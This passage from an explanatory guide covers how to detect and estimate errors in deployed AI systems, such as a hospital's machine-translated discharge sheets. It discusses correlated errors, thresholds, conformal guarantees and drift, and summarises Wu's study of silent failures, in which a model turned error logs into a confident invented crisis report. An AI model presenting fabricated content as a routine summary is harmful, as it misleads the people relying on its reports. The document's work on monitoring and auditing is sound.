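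Both studies used models that are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The models' answers can also be used to flag possible errors rather than to vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so for about 83% of the best model's errors, some other model had the right answer. An auditor who flagged every disagreement would catch those errors, but would also flag the best model's correct answers whenever any of the other 14 models was wrong.

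Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate how often models share errors, because models that get a question wrong may have only three wrong options to choose from. When Tan and colleagues let models write their own answers, different models often made different self-consistent errors. Two models translating a text can likewise garble a sentence in different ways, but if both drop the decimal point from a dose, they will probably give the same wrong dose.

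### Making the second model more independent

Choosing a judge from another company helps only somewhat. In the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher when they shared an architecture, with other factors held constant. Average agreement was 42%, so most of the agreement had other causes.

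Models from different companies can also have related training. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a Cohere translation model that learned to mark errors using another model's annotations, because training on human labels alone had barely improved it. If a hospital used that other model to judge the translations, the judge might overlook the same kinds of errors it missed when annotating the training data. The hospital should ask the vendor which models labelled the training data, and whether the vendor tuned the translator to score well on a particular quality estimation model.

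Tuning translation systems for automatic scores can make the judge less reliable. To examine this effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level comparison on a selection of systems. MetricX-25-QE's agreement with human ratings rose from 0.681 to 0.747, while GEMBA-v2's barely changed.

A judge that is given a source can compare the output with it. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested had to rely on what they had learned in training, so their marks reflected any misconception they shared with the first model. A judge with the English sheet only has to notice that 25 mg and 2.5 mg differ, even if it doesn't know the right dose of warfarin.

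Tools can replace the judge's opinion wherever a mechanical check is possible. For example, the judge could extract the dose from each text and pass both numbers to a program that compares them. But if the judge also tends to lose decimal points, it may read the English as 25 mg, and the program will correctly report that the two numbers match.

A weaker judge can be the better choice if it shares fewer of the translator's errors. Suppose a strong judge shares half of the translator's errors and misses 10% of the rest, so it misses 55% overall. A weaker judge shares only 20% and misses 30% of the rest, or 44% overall. Of the 200 dangerous sheets, 110 would get past the strong judge and 88 past the weaker one. The hospital has to test both judges on the same set of confirmed translation errors and count how many each one misses, because a leaderboard won't show which is better for its purposes.

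## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the audit itself

Most detectors give each output a score, whether they measure the system's own uncertainty or use a second model. The operator picks a threshold and flags every output on the suspicious side of it. A looser threshold catches more wrong outputs but also flags more correct ones.

### How many flags are right

Suppose the hospital picks a threshold at which its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. A month's 10,000 sheets then divide as follows:

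| | Harmful error | No harmful error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 160 out of 650, or about 25%. Three flags in four are false alarms, even though the detector leaves 95% of the sound sheets alone, because there are 49 sound sheets for every harmful one. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong:

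precision = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

With a specificity of 99% and the same sensitivity, the detector would flag only 98 sound sheets, and precision would rise to about 62%. The same 40 harmful sheets would still reach patients. The hospital would probably need a better detector to get this result, since tightening the old one's threshold normally lowers its sensitivity.

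Precision also differs between groups with different error rates. In the earlier breakdown by language, 110 of the 9,000 Spanish sheets and 90 of the 1,000 Haitian Creole sheets had a critical error. If the detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both languages, about 17% of flags on Spanish sheets are correct, compared with about 61% on Haitian Creole sheets. A nurse who learned from the Spanish sheets that most flags are false would be wrong to assume the same about flags on Haitian Creole sheets.

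### What each threshold costs

The table below lists four thresholds for a hypothetical detector. A nurse takes 15 minutes to review each sheet, at $60 an hour, so each review costs $15.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors caught | False alarms | Nurse hours | Cost of each additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 120 | 98 | 55 | $27 |
| 80% | 95% | 160 | 490 | 163 | $162 |
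| 90% | 85% | 180 | 1,470 | 413 | $750 |
| 95% | 60% | 190 | 3,920 | 1,028 | $3,690 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. For example, going from 80% to 90% sensitivity adds 1,000 reviews and catches 20 more errors, at a cost of $750 per additional error caught.

If a missed error costs $2,000 on average, counting the harm to the patient, the hospital should choose 90% sensitivity, because the next ten errors would cost more to catch than to miss. But if the hospital has only one full-time nurse for this work, with about 160 hours a month, it can't go beyond 80%, whatever a missed error costs.

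By the same reasoning, reviewing a single sheet is worthwhile if the probability of a harmful error, multiplied by the cost of missing one, exceeds the cost of the review. Here that means any sheet with a probability above $15 / $2,000, or 0.75%. The hospital can use this rule directly only if its detector gives calibrated probabilities, and many detectors don't.

### Why AUROC does not settle the threshold

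Joining the four thresholds in the table by straight lines gives the detector an AUROC of about 0.93. A second detector that catches 20%, 60%, 95% and 100% of the errors at the same four specificities has a slightly higher AUROC, about 0.94. But at 95% specificity it catches 120 harmful sheets, while the first catches 160. A hospital with one nurse should prefer the first detector, even though a leaderboard based on AUROC would rank the second higher.

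AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare errors are. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested detectors that look for the token where a false statement begins. Such tokens made up 2.4% of its main test set, close to the hospital's 2%. A simple neural network had an AUROC of 0.900 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.330. That area is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens, and random guessing would score 0.024. The network was therefore useful, but most of its flags would be wrong at many thresholds. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to image analysis metrics, gives a similar example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. AUROC is still common as the main measure, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare 16 detection methods.

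Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can behave very differently at the thresholds their makers chose. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared programs that check whether a cited passage supports a claim. On 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels, three of them had these results:

| Program | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
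|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.88 | 54% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 92% | 46% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.90 | 97% | 25% |

Goo and colleagues ran five such programs on the same answers from AI research assistants, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. The programs also disagreed about which citations to flag. If two of the three programs in the table had each flagged 100 citations, both would have flagged about 27 to 30 of the same ones. A vendor that reports 3% unsupported citations may have chosen a program that flags fewer citations than others would.

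### Limiting errors among accepted outputs

An operator can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee by labelling a small sample of outputs. One such method is selective prediction, in which the system abstains on doubtful cases and the guarantee limits the error rate among the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version for image classifiers. For the hospital, the procedure would be:

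1. Draw a random sample of recent sheets and have a bilingual nurse label each one as harmful or sound.
2. For a candidate threshold, remove the sheets that the detector would flag and count the harmful errors among the others.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate at which a count this low would still occur in, say, 10% of samples.
4. Keep the threshold if the bound is no higher than the target. Of the thresholds that pass, use the one that flags the fewest sheets.

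Suppose the target is 1% and the nurse finds two errors in 300 unflagged sheets. The observed rate is 0.67%, but the upper bound is about 1.8%, so the threshold fails. It would pass with two errors in about 530 unflagged sheets, which the nurse would need about 133 hours to label.

A sample drawn this way has at least a 90% chance of producing a threshold that meets the target. This guarantee covers the error rate of all unflagged sheets together, so any particular sheet could still contain an error, and the remaining errors could all be in Haitian Creole.

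Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the allowed chance of failure among the thresholds they test. On a standard collection of small photographs, with a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, their classifier answered for 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

The margin between the observed rate and the bound matters because a threshold that only just passes on a sample has about an even chance of failing on new data. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used 500 labelled examples to set thresholds for judge models that compare summaries. The target was for the judges to agree with most human annotators at least 90% of the time, with 90% confidence. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the paper's method, which used three judge models in sequence, met the target in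 90.8% of runs. Choosing a threshold that merely met the target on the sample, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, succeeded in only 47.5% of runs. The comparison isn't exact because the judges differed, but both approaches accepted a similar share of cases.

Loosening the rule for accepting outputs can raise or lower the error rate among accepted outputs, because each newly accepted output may be wrong or right. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which this causes a published method to miss its target, because it accepts as many outputs as the sample appears to allow. Their method starts from a threshold already certified as safe on separate data and moves only a limited distance beyond it. When the starting threshold is barely safe, their method can certify little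 or no further movement.

### Limiting missed errors

The hospital may instead want a guarantee about sensitivity, for example that the detector will miss at most 10% of harmful errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple procedure for this kind of target. The hospital collects *n* harmful translations, scores them and loosens the threshold until the number it misses, *m*, satisfies:

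(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 10%

The added 1 counts the next harmful translation as missed. With 25 known errors, the threshold has to catch at least 24, because missing one gives an acceptable 2/26 (7.7%) but missing two gives 3/26 (11.5%), which is too high.

The proof assumes that the next error is exchangeable with the 25 in the collection, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places when all are ranked by suspicion. The threshold is the 24th most suspicious score in the collection, so it catches the new error with a probability of at least 24/26, or 92%. If the hospital had taken 90% of 25, rounded down, and used the 22nd score instead, the probability would be 22/26, or 85%, which is below the target.

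The full method also handles errors of different sizes. Its general condition is:

*n* / (*n* + 1) × average loss + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

Here the loss measures how bad the result is for each labelled case, and *B* is the largest possible loss. The loss must never increase as the threshold loosens. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on images of gut growths, where the loss was the share of each growth that the program failed to mark. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

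The guarantee is an average over both the labelled cases and the new one, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also explains, so an individual detector may fall short of it. If many hospitals each collected 25 errors and followed the procedure, their detectors would catch 92% of new errors on average, but about 27% of the hospitals would have a detector that catches fewer than 90%. No hospital could tell from its 25 cases whether its detector was one of these. The average can also hide differences between groups. A detector that catches 99% of the Spanish errors and 79% of the Haitian Creole ones could still catch 90% overall.

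The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. A poor detector can reach 90% sensitivity by flagging almost every sheet, and with fewer than nine known errors the formula requires it to do so. At an error rate of 2%, finding 25 harmful errors by random sampling would require reading about 1,250 sheets, which would take about 312 hours.

An operator can use the same calculation to limit false alarms, with correct outputs as the labelled cases. *ConformalGuard* (2026) did this for classifiers that decide whether to block an action, with a target of flagging at most 1% of legitimate cases. With 100 labelled cases, the false-alarm rate was below the target on average but could exceed it for a particular sample. The paper recommends collecting at least 1,000 labelled cases and having people review everything until then. The limit lowered some detectors' sensitivity, with GPT-4o's falling from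 89% to 56%, because choosing a threshold doesn't improve how a detector ranks outputs.

### Why drift breaks the guarantee

Suppose the translation vendor releases an update that fixes the obvious errors but not the subtle ones. The hospital's 25 known errors came from the old version, and most had very suspicious scores. The remaining errors look less suspicious, so a larger share of them falls on the safe side of the threshold. The calculation was correct for the old version's errors, but it doesn't apply to the ones the system makes now.

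In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with a grounding filter, which deletes claims from an answer if they score below a threshold. The guarantee is that a chosen share of the filtered answers will contain no false claims. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from smaller open models, that share could fall below the target, with a large drop in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

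Recalibrating the threshold on data with enough of these false claims brought the share of answers free of false claims back up to the target. But the new threshold was so strict that it left many more answers empty, and an empty answer counts as free of false claims. Similarly, a hospital that recalibrates after an update may restore its sensitivity but leave its nurses with far more sheets to review.

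Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a limit on how much a shift can raise the rate of missed errors. The limit is the sum of the statistical distances between each labelled case and the new one. With 25 cases and a distance of 0.02 for each, the sum is 0.5, so the guaranteed maximum rate would rise from 10% to 60%. The true rate might be much lower, but the hospital couldn't rely on that.

When only the mix of inputs changes, the hospital can reweight its labelled cases. For example, if Haitian Creole sheets rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each Haitian Creole case gets a weight of 3 and each Spanish case a weight of 0.78. Reweighting doesn't help after a model update, because the errors have changed and the hospital needs new examples of them.

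Complaints and incident reports would be an easy source of known errors, but they cover only the errors people notice, which are probably also easier for a detector to catch. Goo and colleagues found that whether their guarantee carried over to a new setting depended on how difficult the labelled errors were. They advise each operator to recalibrate on errors from its own system.

### Planting errors and sampling unflagged outputs

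A threshold is useful only if the checks are running. The most direct test is to plant known errors and see whether each check fires. The hospital could take a correct Spanish sheet, introduce one error and run it through the same programs as the real sheets, while blocking it from reaching a patient.

| Planted change | Checks that should fire |
|---|---|
| "2,5 mg" becomes "25 mg" | Number comparison and dose ceiling |
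| "No tome ibuprofeno" becomes "Tome ibuprofeno" | Grounding |
| The line about ibuprofen disappears | Drug-name comparison and grounding from English to Spanish |
| Nothing | None |

The unchanged sheet is needed to catch a broken check that flags everything, which would pass the other three tests. The test should also confirm that flags reach the nurse's screen, since a nurse can't act on a flag that never arrives.

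If the number check catches 50 out of 50 planted overdoses, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of errors like those. This result is only weak evidence of how many of the machine's own errors the check catches, since those may be harder to detect or of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

To find those, a nurse has to read unflagged sheets chosen at random. The nurse should receive flagged and unflagged sheets mixed together, without knowing which is which, because people read more carefully when they expect an error.

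In the example with 80% sensitivity, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged sheets are harmful, or 0.43%. The nurse would need 75 hours to read a random sample of 300 unflagged sheets, and would find no harmful ones about 28% of the time. A sample this size is too small to measure sensitivity well, but it can reveal a detector that has stopped working. If the detector flagged nothing, 2% of unflagged sheets would be harmful, so the nurse would find about six in the sample on average, and none only 0.2% of the time.

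Counting what each check does is a quicker way to notice that it has stopped working. Each check should record when it last ran, how many sheets it read, how many numbers or drug names it found in them, and how many sheets it flagged. The hospital's detector raises about 22 flags a day, so a day with none almost certainly indicates a fault. A check that normally raises one flag a month will often go a week without any, so the hospital has to plant an error to find out whether it works.

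### Wu's study of silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes what happened when such faults went unnoticed in a real system. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that has operated continuously on one Mac since March 2026. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers and sends its owner messages and daily summaries. By June it had 4,286 software tests and a daily audit of 827 checks.

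Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator reported that it was working. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the computer's own software | 1 | A quirk of an old command shell disabled a monitor's alarm about its own failure |
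| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran unfiltered for five days |
| Lost error message | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Error turned into false text | 4 | A model invented a crisis at a technology company |
| Forgotten step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

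The invented crisis began when a malformed character in a web page caused a request to a language model to fail. A logging function then wrote the error messages to the place where the next program read its data. That program prompted another model to find trends in the data, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The owner received it as a routine summary. The most important part of the repair was a three-character change that sent the error messages somewhere else.

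About 70% of the failures were found when a person read the system's output and noticed something odd, such as a shallow or missing summary. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how much the audit had helped. As it stood before each incident, the audit could have prevented none of them, though it could have given partial warning of two. It missed 12 because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that guards added later would wholly or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. Wu describes an audit as "a regression engine, not a prediction engine", meaning that it stops old failures from returning but doesn't foresee new ones.

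Of the 827 checks, 67 had never worked, but the audit counted them as passed for months. The audit program read each check's code from a particular field in a settings file, and these 67 had their code in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran empty code for them, which caused no error. Wu discovered this after planting a violation to test a new check, which passed anyway. Wu now relies on a new check only after it has caught a planted violation.

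Other parts of the audit failed in similar ways. One summary counted checks that had failed but left out those that had crashed, so it showed no problems. A monitoring script stopped and stayed off for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. It now updates a file at regular intervals, and a separate job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. While Wu was investigating a backup that had been failing for 60 days, the operating system blocked several diagnostic tools, and their empty results were recorded as normal.

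Wu later ran 16 planned acts of sabotage against the system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected weak points. The audit caught all 16 only after Wu added guards for the ones it had missed.

These figures come from one system, and the person who runs it also wrote the study. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the system, classify the incidents and draft the paper, and no independent annotators checked the classification. The claim that later guards would block 13 of the 15 is therefore the operators' assessment of their own work, although the incident reports are public.

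Wu also included only failures that the automatic checks had missed, which excludes anything the tests or the audit caught in time. This selection makes a prevention rate of zero almost inevitable, so that rate doesn't mean the audit prevented nothing in those eight weeks. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing too. The account of the 67 empty checks is more reliable because it describes a specific fault that anyone can look for in their own system.

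The 70% figure may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Wu suggests that being an attentive owner who receives everything the assistant sends may have raised the share. At the hospital, a nurse who spent 30 minutes a week checking sheets would read two of about 2,300 and have a 4% chance of finding a harmful error. These checks could reveal a fault in every sheet, such as a missing page, but would almost never find one of the 200 wrong sheets.

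## Estimating the error rate of the whole system

The hospital needs an estimate of the overall error rate to decide whether the translation service meets its limit on harmful errors and whether an update has made the service worse.

### Drift and harm

Many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with older ones and raise an alarm when they differ. This detects drift in the inputs, but drift may leave the error rate unchanged. In flu season, the hospital writes more sheets about fever and antiviral drugs. If the program translates these as well as the others, patients are no worse off. But if an update makes the program drop "not" more often, harmful errors may double, and these tools would not raise an alarm because the English sheets look the same as before.

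In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a tolerance set in advance, and benign if it doesn't. They argue that only harmful shifts should cause an alarm. In one experiment, they trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on altered ones, including digits with motion blur, digits with a zigzag drawn over them, and digits moved to a different position. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently pushed the error rate past the tolerance, though it is arguably the mildest to the human eye.

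Drift scores can be hard to interpret. For example, in *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023), Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues ran three commercial programs on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic to detect consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. They compared each month's outputs with the previous month's, using a divergence score that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The first program's score was between 0.05 and 0.11 until May 2020, then jumped to 0.44 in June, after COVID-19 had arrived.

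The researchers also proposed using divergence between programs as a substitute for accuracy, with less divergence suggesting better performance. In June, the first program's divergence from the second rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its divergence from the third fell from 0.52 to 0.17. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that the third program had always reported consolidation too often, and that the pandemic made its reports look right. None of these scores measures errors, so the clinic can't tell from the jump alone whether its main program had become less accurate or had correctly found more disease.

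### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Suppose 300 discharge sheets a month contain the abbreviation "OD", as in "one drop OD", and the program always translates it as "una vez al día" (once a day). Some doctors use "OD" for "once daily" and others for *oculus dexter*, the right eye. If the hospital's doctors mean "once daily", the 300 translations are correct and the service's error rate is 2%. If they mean the right eye, and these sheets contain no other harmful error, 500 sheets are wrong and the rate is 5%.

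The English sheets, the translations and the program's confidence are the same in both cases. Any calculation that uses only these gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong for at least one.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this limit. Even an auditor who knows everything about the old cases, including their correct answers, and everything about the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if a further assumption fixes how the new inputs relate to their correct answers. Without one, the problem is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. This is because an auditor who could always calculate accuracy could compare two classifiers that differ only on one input, and the more accurate one would give the correct answer for that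 input.

Statisticians often make one of two assumptions about a shift. One, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each correct answer for a given input stays the same. The other, called label shift, is that the mix of correct answers changes but the distribution of inputs that share a correct answer stays the same. Garg and colleagues showed that the two assumptions can imply different error rates for the same data.

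For example, a hypothetical X-ray program reports pneumonia whenever an image is cloudy. After launch, cloudy images rise from 180 to 500 in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before launch | After launch, under label shift | After launch, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy images | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| Cloudy, with pneumonia | 90 | 450 | 250 |
| Clear, with pneumonia | 10 | 50 | 6 |
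| Errors | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 256 (26%) |

The program reports pneumonia in 500 patients in both the label-shift and covariate-shift columns. In the label-shift column, an epidemic has made pneumonia more common. The disease still makes images cloudy in 90% of the patients who have it, and the program is as accurate as before. In the covariate-shift column, the clinic has started to see older patients with scarred lungs. More images are cloudy, and half of them still come from patients with pneumonia, so there are many more false alarms.

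A few labels would distinguish these two cases. If a doctor checked the diagnosis for 20 of the cloudy images, about 18 would turn out to be pneumonia in the epidemic and about 10 in the other case.

### Average thresholded confidence

Some methods accept the need for an assumption and try to find one that often holds. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which assumes that the relationship between low confidence and errors stays roughly the same. For the hospital, it would work like this:

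1. Take the 500 translations that the hospital checked before launch, and suppose 10 of them (2%) contained a harmful error.
2. Find the confidence threshold with exactly 10 of the 500 translations below it, say 0.62. These don't have to be the 10 wrong ones, because only the number has to match.
3. Count how many of this month's 10,000 translations fall below 0.62. If there are 350, the estimated error rate is 3.5%.

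The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, but it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, because errors above the threshold and correct outputs below it can cancel out.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for ATC and for simply averaging the classifier's confidence. Both methods were applied after the same calibration step. This version of ATC scores confidence by the entropy of all the class probabilities.

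| Test | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected anew or in other styles | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews by new users | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was much better than the alternative, but it did badly when the classifier had to label new kinds of animal. In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues also found a distribution shift that makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

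An average gap of 1.6 percentage points is small for a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time. At the hospital, where the true error rate is 2%, the gap would be nearly as large as the rate itself, so the method could miss a doubling of harmful errors. The method would fail completely on the "OD" sheets, because the program's confidence is the same whichever meaning the doctor intended.

### D3M: disagreement among plausible models

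Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect a decline in performance without estimating its size. Their method, D3M, compares different models that fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar inputs. If they disagree much more on new inputs, the training data no longer determines the answer, and the deployed model may be wrong.

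Training many models would be expensive, so D3M varies only the last layer of one model:

1. In training, the last layer learns a probability distribution over the scores for each answer, instead of a single set of scores.
2. For calibration, the program draws a batch of familiar cases that it did not train on. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch, measures how often each set differs from the model's usual answers, and records the largest disagreement rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
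3. After release, the program calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the figure is higher than in, say, 95% of the calibration batches.

Suppose the largest disagreement rate was below 18% in 95% of the calibration batches. A new batch with a rate of 24% would raise an alarm, but one with 15% would not. None of these steps requires the correct answers to the new cases, and after calibration the program no longer needs the training data, which matters when that data consists of medical records.

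Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records from over 200,000 patients in seven hospitals, a collection identified on their project page as GEMINI. The model they monitored used about 900 pieces of information to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on older records and followed it in half-year steps from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while several methods that measure only the distance between old and new data raised many over the same period.

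To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with increasing shares of patients over 85. The model's performance fell, and D3M raised alarms more often as the share of older patients grew. But the shift was extreme, and the other methods detected it too. About 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The hospital results are therefore stronger evidence that D3M ignores harmless drift than that it catches a gradual, natural decline.

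The researchers also tested D3M on three smaller collections where they knew the model had become worse. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Collection | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 99% |
| New photographs of familiar objects | 40% | 45% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

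Small batches gave unstable results. With 50 heart disease records, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. The averages include only runs in which the false-alarm rate on familiar data stayed below 10%, and the researchers kept starting new runs until they had ten such runs. An operator can do the same check before release, but should expect some calibrations to fail and need repeating.

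The mathematical guarantee for D3M covers an idealised version that chooses between two answers. It also assumes that the correct answer to an input never changes, which excludes cases like "OD". Even when a harmful shift affects only the inputs, the method can fail if the plausible models disagree on familiar cases at least as much as on new ones. It then detects harm barely more often than it raises false alarms, however many cases it examines. A more accurate starting model makes this failure less likely.

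The hospital couldn't use D3M on a vendor's translation program, because D3M requires changing the program's last layer. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the method doesn't yet work for classifiers that operators build by prompting a language model.

### What 400 labels buy

A random sample avoids these assumptions because it measures the errors themselves. Suppose a bilingual nurse checks 400 sheets chosen at random from the month's 10,000, which takes 100 hours, and finds eight with a harmful error. The estimate is 8 / 400 = 2%, with a 95% margin of:

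1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between about 0.6% and 3.4%. This formula is rough for rare errors, and an exact calculation gives about 0.9% to 3.9%. If the true rate were 1%, the hospital's limit, a sample of 400 would contain eight or more errors only about one time in 20. So this sample is fairly good evidence that the service exceeds the limit, whereas the sample of 100 was inconclusive.

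Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. With 1,600 sheets, the margin would fall to about 0.7 points, but the nurse would need 400 hours. Estimates for a single language are also much less precise. About 40 of the 400 sheets would be in Haitian Creole, and with a true error rate of 9%, the margin would be about 9 points. To narrow that margin, the hospital would have to sample a larger share of the Haitian Creole sheets, then give each one less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

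If nurses already review every flagged sheet, the hospital can use its extra labels on the unflagged ones. In the earlier example, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 650 sheets, and the review finds 160 harmful ones. Suppose a nurse also checks 400 random unflagged sheets and finds two errors. That rate suggests about 47 errors among all 9,350 unflagged sheets, for a total of 207, or 2.1% of all sheets. The exact 95% range is about 1.7% to 3.3%, narrower than the range from 400 sheets drawn from the whole month. This estimate assumes that nurses catch every error in the flagged sheets.

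### Correcting the flag rate

The hospital might hope to avoid labelling by using the detector's flags. It can't use the flag rate directly, because the detector flags 6.5% of sheets and only 2% are harmful. But if it knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for false alarms and missed errors. For an error rate *p*, the expected flag rate is:

flag rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

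Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.02, the correct rate of 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction works only while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the ward adopts a new sheet layout that confuses the detector, and specificity slips from 95% to 93%. The translations are as good as before, but the detector now flags 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 8.46% of sheets. The formula, still using the old specificity, gives (0.0846 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4.6%. The hospital would wrongly conclude that harmful errors had more than doubled from 2%.

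The opposite mistake, missing a real rise in errors, is more dangerous. Suppose an update doubles the error rate to 4%, but the new errors are subtle and sensitivity falls to 42.5%. The flag rate is then 0.04 × 0.425 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.5%, the same as before, so the formula still gives an error rate of 2%.

Because errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity figure is off by one percentage point, the estimated error rate changes by about 1.3 points. To measure specificity to within one point, a nurse would have to label about 1,800 correct sheets, taking around 450 hours. Labeling a direct sample of 400 sheets gives a more trustworthy error rate with less than a quarter of the work.

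### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's verdicts on all cases with human labels on a few. The labels measure how wrong the model's verdicts are at present, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on an old estimate of its sensitivity and specificity. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use it to monitor deployed systems. For the hospital, their estimate can be written as:

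error rate in the sample + *w* × (flag rate in all sheets − flag rate in the sample)

The weight *w* sets how much the estimate relies on the flags. The plain form uses a weight of 1, and the tuned form uses whichever weight gives the smallest margin. A weight of 0 leaves the ordinary sample estimate.

Suppose the nurse's 400 sheets include nine harmful errors (2.25%) and 30 flagged sheets (7.5%). The detector flagged 6.5% of sheets across the whole month, so the sample has a larger share of flagged sheets than the month did, and its error rate is probably a little high too.

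| Method | Weight | Calculation | Estimate | Expected 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample alone | 0 | 2.25% | 2.25% | ± 1.4 points |
| Plain form | 1 | 2.25% + 1 × (6.5% − 7.5%) | 1.25% | ± 2.2 points |
| Tuned form | 0.24 | 2.25% + 0.24 × (6.5% − 7.5%) | 2.01% | ± 1.2 points |

The plain form overcorrects because most flags are false alarms, so an extra percentage point of flagged sheets doesn't mean an extra percentage point of harmful ones.

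To find the margin of the plain form, score each sheet 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the detector flagged it:

1. The result is 1 for the 0.4% of sheets that are missed errors, −1 for the 4.9% that are false alarms, and 0 for the rest.
2. The average is 0.004 − 0.049 = −0.045, and the average square is 0.004 + 0.049 = 0.053.
3. The variance is 0.053 − 0.045² = 0.051, so the standard deviation is about 0.226.
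4. For 400 sheets, the margin is 1.96 × 0.226 / √400 = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The errors alone have a variance of only 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Subtracting the flags at full weight therefore adds more noise than it removes. The best weight is the covariance between errors and flags, divided by the variance of the flags:

*w* = (0.016 − 0.02 × 0.065) / (0.065 × 0.935) = 0.0147 / 0.0608 = 0.24

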